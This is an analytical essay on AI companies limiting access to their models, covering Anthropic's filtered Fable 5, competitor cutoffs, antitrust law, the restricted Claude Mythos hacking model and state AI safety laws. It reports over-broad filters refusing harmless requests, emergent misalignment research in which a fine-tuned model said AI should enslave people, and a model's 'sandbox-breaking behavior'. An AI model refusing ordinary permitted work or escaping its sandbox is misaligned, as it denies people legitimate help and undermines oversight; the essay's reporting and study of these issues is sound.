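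Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities in a few companies slows scientific progress. He joked that Fable would refuse to help with AI for cancer research. The joke exaggerated the limit on AI development, which targeted a fairly narrow kind of engineering. But Fable's visible filters could be far too broad. Understanding AI found that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to Opus.

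thezvi defended Anthropic's right to withhold the help, arguing that a company may reasonably refuse to let customers use its product to build a competing one. Few people would expect a carmaker to lend its robots to another carmaker. However, this is a commercial defence. It works equally well for a company that doesn't care about safety, so it can't show that Anthropic acted out of caution.

### What Anthropic changed

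Late on 10 June, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and announced that it would make the limits visible. In its apps, Opus 4.8 now answers requests that trigger the filter, and Anthropic tells the user when this happens. In the API, Anthropic blocks these requests by default and gives a reason, but developers can choose to have another model answer automatically.

Anthropic said it had hidden the limits to make them harder to evade. If people can see when a filter catches them, they can reword the request until it passes. Anthropic then has to broaden the filter, which then catches more harmless requests by mistake. Hidden limits could be narrower, and Anthropic could release the model sooner. After the change, the company warned users to expect more mistakes while it improved the filter.

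This is a real trade-off, but Anthropic had accepted the drawbacks of visible filters for hacking and biology, where a mistake could be far more dangerous. It is hard to see why a filter on requests for help designing a training system needed more secrecy than one on requests for help attacking a hospital's computers. If Anthropic's main worry was blocking too many harmless requests, it could have made the AI-development filter visible and started with only the most obvious cases.

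Anthropic's reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the one about withholding help, because Anthropic still restricted the same kinds of AI development. According to thezvi, Ball thought Anthropic had quickly done the right thing and that its remaining safeguards were crude but basically necessary. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust.

The restriction is weak evidence of caution because Anthropic gave up only some sales to a small group of customers, many of whom might have used the model to compete with it. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had also limited its own use of Mythos 5 for AI development, or let independent experts decide which laboratories had adequate safeguards.

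### Three customers lose access

Contract terms and filters restrict particular uses. Suppliers have also cut off customers for being competitors, or because a competitor owned them or was about to buy them.

Windsurf made a code editor that let programmers use models from several companies. In spring 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to buy the company for about $3 billion. Early in June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for Claude 3.5 and 3.7 with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Some Windsurf customers had to connect their own Anthropic accounts to keep using Claude.

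Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch event that week that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, and another start-up, Cognition, bought the company instead. Windsurf then regained full access to Claude, although Anthropic was still short of capacity and announced new limits on Claude Code that month. The prospect of OpenAI owning Windsurf was therefore probably a bigger reason for restricting Windsurf's access than the shortage was.

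On 1 August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. According to Wired's sources, OpenAI had been comparing Claude with its own models on coding, creative writing and safety, including how Claude answered prompts about self-harm and child sexual abuse. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test competitors' models to measure progress and improve safety, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

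Each company had a reasonable point, because a test done for safety can also show a developer where a competitor's model is better and so what to improve in its own. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month, the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Competitors can evidently give each other access for safety research while refusing ordinary commercial access, at least when both want to.

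The third case is Cursor, a code editor made by Anysphere. SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models, bought Anysphere in 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. That gave Cursor 76 days to prepare, compared with less than five for Windsurf. The date was only a proposal, so Cursor may not have lost access that day.

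The Windsurf, OpenAI and Cursor cases look like ordinary disputes between competitors, and the suppliers mostly presented them that way. Anthropic did not publicly justify the Windsurf decision on safety grounds. When Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access, OpenAI cited safety to defend its use of Claude, while Anthropic cited its terms and left an exception for safety tests. OpenAI titled its Cursor announcement "Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX", which ties that decision to the new owner.

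Companies that make coding tools are especially exposed to such decisions because their suppliers also compete with them. Anthropic sells Claude Code and OpenAI sells Codex, so either can decide that a customer has become too much of a competitor. Cursor had already reduced this risk by basing its Composer 2 model on Kimi, an open model that no supplier can withdraw.

### What outside researchers can use

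Academic researchers usually compete with AI companies much less than Cursor does, but they depend on the same suppliers. Developers offer them some help, mostly as API credits. The table lists the main academic programmes that the companies advertised in 2025 and the model weights each company publishes.

| Developer | Help with using closed models | Weights researchers can download |
|---|---|---|
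| OpenAI | Up to $1,000 of API credit for research on responsible use of AI | gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | Free API credit for safety research, and up to $20,000 for selected science projects | None for Claude |
| Google | API credit and higher usage limits for selected academics | Gemma |
| Meta | No comparable programme for most of the Llama period, when its best models were open | Llama, and since 2026 some Muse models |

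Credit runs out quickly on the most expensive models. Fable 5 launched at $50 per million tokens of output, according to Interconnects. If a researcher gave it 500 programming tasks and it wrote 100,000 tokens on each, the output alone would cost $2,500. She would have to pay again to repeat the test and check that the result wasn't a fluke.

Researchers must also accept the supplier's conditions. thezvi notes that Fable users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which could rule out work with confidential medical records. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that researchers avoid some useful safety tests because a company might suspend their accounts or sue them. They asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Such a promise would place little burden on a developer and would help many researchers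 more than a few hundred dollars of credit.

The bans on building competing models can also hinder academics. In 2023 a group at Stanford University trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The group prohibited commercial use of Alpaca partly because OpenAI's terms banned competing models. OpenAI's later exception for classification models would not have helped, because Alpaca was a general assistant and the group wanted others to use it.

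Developers can also withdraw closed models, a problem that open-weight models avoid. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a code-writing model whose name it later reused for a coding tool. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that about a hundred academic papers had used the model. After researchers complained, OpenAI kept it available through its research programme.

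Research on "emergent misalignment" shows how much more researchers can learn when they have a model's weights. In February 2025 Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The researchers could observe this behaviour through the API, but without its weights they could not look inside the model to find out what had changed.

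Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied the same effect in an open Qwen model later that year. They found a direction in the model's internal activity linked to the harmful behaviour, and removing it greatly reduced that behaviour. OpenAI's researchers made a related discovery inside GPT-4o, which only OpenAI could examine. Without open models, the public would have had to rely on the developer's explanation of its own product.

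Open models are still an imperfect substitute for closed ones. Many academics can't afford to run the best open models, so they study much smaller ones, and their findings may not apply to the most capable closed models. Researchers need access to both. A developer could give a few independent groups deeper access to its closed models under contract, without publishing the weights. Anthropic already planned to let vetted users apply Mythos 5 to biology, and it could offer AI safety researchers something similar.

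### When may a supplier refuse a competitor?

In the United States, a company can usually choose its customers. The Supreme Court recognized this right in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), provided the company was not trying to create or maintain a monopoly. Courts are reluctant to force companies to help their competitors, partly because a company may invest less in a product it has to share. Courts would also have to set a fair price and supervise the sale, which judges are poorly equipped to do.

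The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). Aspen Skiing ran three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It ended the arrangement and then refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Aspen Skiing. A company that turns down a profitable sale may be hoping to earn more later, once the competitor has gone.

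A federal appeals court set out the exception in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). A supplier may have a duty to deal with a competitor if it ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement, its only conceivable reason for doing so was to give up money now for higher profits later from excluding competition, and it already sells the product to similar customers. Even then, monopoly law applies only if the supplier has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it.

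Windsurf's case resembles Aspen's in that Windsurf wanted to pay and Anthropic was selling Claude to similar companies. But Anthropic was short of computing capacity and could reasonably worry about OpenAI gaining a closer view of how programmers used Claude. Anthropic also competed with OpenAI and Google, and Windsurf continued to offer other companies' models. OpenAI's decision on Cursor would raise the same question about monopoly power. Having the best model for a few months is very different from controlling the market, especially when open models follow within about six months.

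European law could be stricter, but only if the company were dominant. Under the *Bronner* judgment (1998), a dominant company generally has to supply a competitor only if the product is indispensable, the refusal would probably eliminate competition, and the company has no good reason to refuse. In a 2025 case about Google's refusal to admit another company's app to Android Auto, the EU's Court of Justice held that the product need not be indispensable if the company developed its platform for others to use. An AI company's API fits that description fairly well. The court still allowed refusals that have an objective justification, such as security.

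Bans on building competing models raise a separate issue because the customer has agreed to them. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with business customers outside Europe and the UK. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court decided that judges should weigh whether such restrictions between businesses help competition more than they harm it. A narrow ban on copying Claude would be easier to defend than a broad ban on using it to build any competing product.

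Fable's hidden limits may also have raised a consumer-protection question. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about something important, and it generally doesn't accept a disclosure that customers are unlikely to notice. Anthropic had disclosed the limits on page 13 of a 319-page document. It was arguable whether that was enough, but Anthropic made the limits visible before anyone had to decide.

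The legal risk would be much greater if several AI companies agreed to refuse the same competitor. Antitrust law treats agreements between competitors more strictly than decisions each company makes alone, and a sincere concern for safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that want to restrict dangerous customers together would therefore face less legal risk if a law specified whom to refuse.

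## Claude Mythos and the release of models to selected customers

Two months before it limited Fable 5's help with AI development for almost every customer, Anthropic withheld an entire model from most customers. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, warned that the model was too good at hacking to release widely, and gave it to about 50 organisations so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

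### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Its outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5.

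According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected that other developers would soon reach the same level and that some of them would not be careful.

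The choice of partners is easy to defend on safety grounds, because a flaw in Windows or Linux affects far more people than one in a small company's app. The choice also suited Anthropic, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all invested in it or agreed to, and the first three resell Claude through their cloud services.

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check how well it chose them.

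### What outside testers found

The best independent evidence is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute first gave the model capture-the-flag challenges, which required it to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges. No model had solved any of these before April 2025.

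The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts in May and also completed a second network that the first version had failed to complete.

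These simulated networks were easier to attack than most real ones because nobody was defending them and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

The tests therefore support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but give less support to the idea that no other model matched it. The institute had estimated in February that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards and offered a less restricted version to security workers it had vetted.

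### The charge that fear was marketing

David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to market its products, though he conceded that the cyber findings looked real. Competitors made the same charge, including Sam Altman, who compared the launch to telling people you are about to drop a bomb on them and then selling them a shelter. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a milder suspicion among observers, that Anthropic emphasised safety to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. The article itself considers it reasonable to offer both a restricted version and a public one while security teams prepare.

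Anthropic publicised the danger of Claude Mythos. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company issued a 244-page model card, the first it had published for a model it wasn't selling commercially. A sincere company would also have publicised the danger, because defenders had to know about it to prepare.

Anthropic answered the charge largely with evidence that others could check. It described several flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash of the description, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the full description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written the same text in April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing early discoveries afterwards, but it doesn't show how serious the flaws were. Axios'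 *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some security experts question how many of the flaws found by AI tools are new or easy to exploit.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer with no stake in the launch, titled his post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

The cost of the restriction to Anthropic is harder to judge. From April to June it gave up sales of its best model to nearly all its customers, but it may not have had the computing capacity to serve them. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Anthropic included it in subscriptions for only two weeks and promised to restore it once capacity allowed. If Anthropic was already short of chips in April, it lost little by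 selling its best model only to a few large customers at a high price.

The timing of Fable 5's release also looks odd. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later it released Fable 5 with such safeguards. The most charitable explanation is that Anthropic was waiting for filters that were both strong and precise, but settled for strong ones that also blocked a lot of harmless work. Even so, customers who read the 2 June announcement had little reason to expect a release so soon.

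Critics who accuse Anthropic of marketing are probably right that it benefited, but probably wrong if they mean that it made up the danger. Sacks's concession matters because he is one of the company's most persistent critics. Anthropic has continued to use the model's hacking skill to sell it. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the current version, lists a score of 76 per cent on one cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 61 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. According to a footnote, the two companies' models were tested on different tasks, which makes the comparison nearly meaningless.

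### The June export directive

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

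Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls for this kind of purpose. The order came after Amazon researchers reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards.

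Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the weakness was narrow and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. It later reported that weaker models already on the market could do what the researchers had described. One of these was an open Kimi model from Moonshot, which no such order could have recalled.

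On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, about 18 days after Anthropic withdrew it. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company had agreed to do:

- It would give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release.
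- It would tell officials promptly about serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a stricter filter, which it expected to block harmless coding requests more often. CyberScoop judged that this would probably make Fable 5 even less useful for defending computers. The customers disadvantaged by the settlement therefore included some of the defenders Anthropic had said it wanted to help.

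Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. No general law required such approval, but after June, any American developer with a similar model had reason to restrict it before officials did.

The directive also suggests that using fear to advertise is risky. If a company says publicly that its model can break into any major operating system, officials may well worry about who is using it. We don't know how much Anthropic's warnings influenced the directive, but a company interested only in sales would have had good reason to say less.

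### How customers qualify now

In October Anthropic replaced most of its private selection of customers with a three-level application process. The table summarises the terms of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as of early December.

| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days |
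| Red Team Access | Organisations | Attacking systems with permission, to test them | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids, with permission | 25 | None |

Individual applicants must show government identification and may have to take a live photograph. Organisations must give their registration details and confirm that they have certain security controls. A company that tests other companies' systems also needs evidence of its experience, such as an accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A small company without any of these can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and supplies a recent report or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest level together with the US government. It normally keeps members'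 data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives several grounds for refusing applicants. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can keep using the general models and can reapply after a week.

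Everyone else gets Fable, the filtered version. In early testing, the current Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic, which also says the filters are as robust as before.

Since August, companies on Claude's Enterprise plan have also been able to have Mythos scan their code through a product called Claude Security, without using the model directly. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because it lets someone steer the model towards harm. This restriction fits the danger better than the original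 one did, because it gives many more people the repairs without giving them the means of attack.

### OpenAI and Google restrict their models too

OpenAI at first presented its approach as an alternative to Anthropic's. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, it expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity". OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promises objective criteria, such as identity checks, and rejects centrally deciding "who gets to defend themselves".

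OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. It reserved the model for customers who passed the highest level of checks, and started with a limited group. The main difference between the two companies in April was that OpenAI planned to give many more people access to a model that was probably less capable than Anthropic's.

The difference narrowed during the year. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber danger in its safety framework. It limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI had become more restrictive as its models became more capable. In October Anthropic loosened its restrictions by letting individuals apply for access. Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced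 the model on 30 September. Google's restriction is weaker evidence of concern about hacking, because companies often begin with a few customers to find faults or save computing capacity.

Competitors disagreed about this practice in public and then adopted it, possibly because they all found the same danger in their models, profit from selecting customers, or want to avoid an order like the one in June.

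Fear of the government could help explain the limits on Astra and Argon, but not how the practice began, because OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February and Anthropic started Glasswing in April, both before the directive. Profit is a plausible explanation in every case. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that selective access lets both companies make money from hacking abilities they would otherwise have to keep off the market, as they consider selling shares to the public.

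OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra is evidence against the idea that selective release was simply Anthropic's marketing. OpenAI had criticised the practice and could have used a more open Astra to try to win customers from Anthropic. Together with the British test results, its decision makes a shared danger the most likely main reason for the restrictions, but this evidence doesn't show whether each company restricted its model by the right amount.

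### Who gains from selection

The chosen organisations gained a head start. By June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Most people use software that these organisations maintain, so the public also benefits, but only once somebody fixes the flaws. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them. If open models reach the same hacking skill in six or seven months, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, the members had until about October or November to finish repairs before attackers could download a model comparable to the first Mythos Preview.

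Security companies gained a more lasting advantage. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had access in April, when many of their smaller competitors did not. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Since August, Anthropic has also been working with selected partners to build Mythos into their products. A hospital that already buys one of these products gets better protection without applying for access itself, and the company selling it can offer something its competitors can't buy elsewhere.

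The October rules help small companies but are still a poor fit for freelancers who are paid to test clients' systems. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover that work, and using the model for clients requires separate approval. Like the ban on Chinese-owned customers, these restrictions place some of the burden on people who follow the rules.

Money is another barrier. The British testers allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks, and the model was still improving at that limit. An attempt of that length would have cost at most $12,500 at Mythos Preview's prices and would cost at most $4,000 at Mythos 5.2's. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, reports the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders may have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Wider access would not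 solve this problem for a small charity. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for open-source security, announced in August, will help some volunteer projects.

Foreign users face more uncertainty than American ones. The June directive cut off their access because of their nationality, regardless of how careful they were, and the US government now helps decide who gets the highest level of access. A European bank may reasonably hesitate to build its defences around a model that the US government can withdraw at short notice.

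Anthropic gave up some sales and gave away a large amount of usage credit, though credits cost a developer less than their listed value. In return it gained publicity, close relations with the largest technology companies, and a say in which security companies have the best tools. It suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such work, but it still makes most of the decisions itself. An independent body would remove much of the suspicion, because the people choosing the customers would no longer be selling to them.

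## Safety laws and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic called for laws on powerful AI long before it had a model like Mythos to restrict, and its critics suspected a commercial motive. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called Anthropic "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

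He was replying to Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had helped announce GPT-2. Clark had just published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", which compared people today to a child frightened by shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark thought that people who looked closely at AI would find a real creature that its makers did not fully understand. He said he was both optimistic and deeply afraid, and he encouraged the public to demand more information from AI companies.

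Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* in The Decoder. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and would have preferred a single national standard, but had backed a California law because Congress was slow. A week later Amodei pointed out that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that Anthropic sold to tens of thousands of start-ups and had no reason to harm them.

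That last argument is only partly convincing. Start-ups that build apps on Claude are Anthropic's customers, but those that train their own models compete with it. Anthropic could profit from a law that hurt only its competitors.

### What would have to be true

Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026. As Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, describes it, Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open models. For this to be right, four things have to be true:

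1. Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI.
2. Its warnings lead governments to pass laws they would not otherwise have passed.
3. Those laws burden smaller developers, or developers of open models, more than they burden Anthropic.
4. Anthropic supports the laws for that reason.

The claim that Anthropic exaggerates the dangers of AI has become harder to defend about hacking. In October 2025 Anthropic was mostly making predictions, but the British government's tests of Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in have since shown that the danger is real. The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner, so Anthropic could still be exaggerating that danger.

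Anthropic does influence lawmakers, but less than Sacks suggested. California's legislature passed a much stricter bill in 2024 without Anthropic's full endorsement, which suggests that state politicians did not need the company to frighten them into regulating AI.

### What the companies did about state laws

California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead, while Meta argued that the bill would discourage open releases by making developers answer for what other people did with their models.

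Anthropic asked California legislators to weaken SB 1047 by dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to act before a model had caused harm. They made many of the changes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, without quite endorsing it. Newsom vetoed it. Amodei later wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had mixed feelings about the bill because a law written too early could waste effort on requirements that turned out not to matter. Anthropic's request fits poorly with the charge of regulatory capture, because a company trying to burden its competitors had little reason to soften the bill. However, Anthropic would also have had to obey the law, which gave it a reason of its own to want a weaker one.

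California's next attempt, SB 53, required less of developers. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, describes Anthropic as the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it", and Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it.

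New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Clark criticised an early version in June 2025 because he thought its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law before signing it that December, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result. Amodei lists the act, SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, from early 2026, among the transparency laws that Anthropic helped to pass.

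In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were backing different versions of a Massachusetts bill, according to Axios. Anthropic had endorsed a version that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports on the results. It also let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

Anthropic has therefore usually supported stricter state laws than its large competitors, though not the strictest proposed. But the laws that passed required little of any leading developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by a Washington research institute, found that the strictest bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic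 wrote one safety document to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate one as its real policy. A company's support for a law it can satisfy with some extra paperwork is weak evidence of sincerity, and for the same reason such a law does little to hurt competitors.

### Who pays for compliance

Safety laws can still favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a law costs every developer $5 million a year for testing staff, auditors and lawyers. The table uses invented figures to compare three developers, first with no exemption and then with an exemption for those with revenue below $500 million, like the one in Illinois.

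| Invented developer | Yearly revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with a $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | $20 billion | $5 million (0.025% of revenue) | $5 million (0.025%) |
| Growing | $510 million | $5 million (about 1%) | $5 million (about 1%) |
| Small | $50 million | $5 million (10%) | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the small developer spends 400 times as large a share of its revenue as the large one. It may have to raise prices or stop training models, while the large developer is barely affected. This is the situation Sacks describes. The threshold removes the small developer's cost.

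But the threshold creates a problem for a growing developer. Suppose it earned $490 million last year and keeps 10 per cent of any extra revenue as profit. If it grows to $510 million, it earns $2 million more in profit but owes $5 million in compliance costs, leaving it $3 million worse off than if it had not grown. It has to reach $540 million to break even. It might hold back a product or sell itself to a larger company, and either would benefit the companies already far above the threshold. A law could reduce this effect by phasing in its requirements. The compliance cost is also small compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so it would rarely decide whether a serious competitor survives.

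A revenue threshold protects open-model developers that earn little, but Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that federal rules also cover companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company could then be covered even if it gave its models away. Meta can easily afford $5 million, but it would lose much more if a mandatory test blocked its open model and passed an equally capable closed one because the closed model's developer could still control its use. Start-ups that had planned to build on the open model would be unable to, even though the law exempted them.

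Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The exemptions support his claim with regard to compliance costs, but they help open models much less.

Kahn compares AI to restaurants. San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily, and large chains probably find the rules easier to follow, yet the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but San Francisco can lose a few restaurants without customers noticing. Only a handful of companies can train frontier models, so discouraging even one of them could weaken competition.

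### Money on each side

Most of the industry's known election money has gone to opponents of state AI laws. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules, raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

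Anthropic gave $20 million that month to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei thanks Brad Carson, a former congressman who helped found that network, among others, for commenting on his June essay.

The companies also lobby directly. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million on all its interests, of which AI was only one. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Its lobbying has also covered issues other than safety, including at least $90,000 spent in California over about a year to promote policies that favour data centres.

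If spending money to influence the rules is a sign of capture, the accusation applies at least as well to the companies that oppose regulation. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would have to obey these laws if they grew, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the case for dropping safety rules to win a race with China persists largely because it serves technology companies that want to avoid accountability. The paper also disputes that good regulation slows innovation, though much of the research it relies on concerns environmental rules.

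### One federal law or fifty state laws

Companies that sell in every state have an obvious reason to want one national law. The argument is over how strict that law should be and whether it should preempt, or override, state laws.

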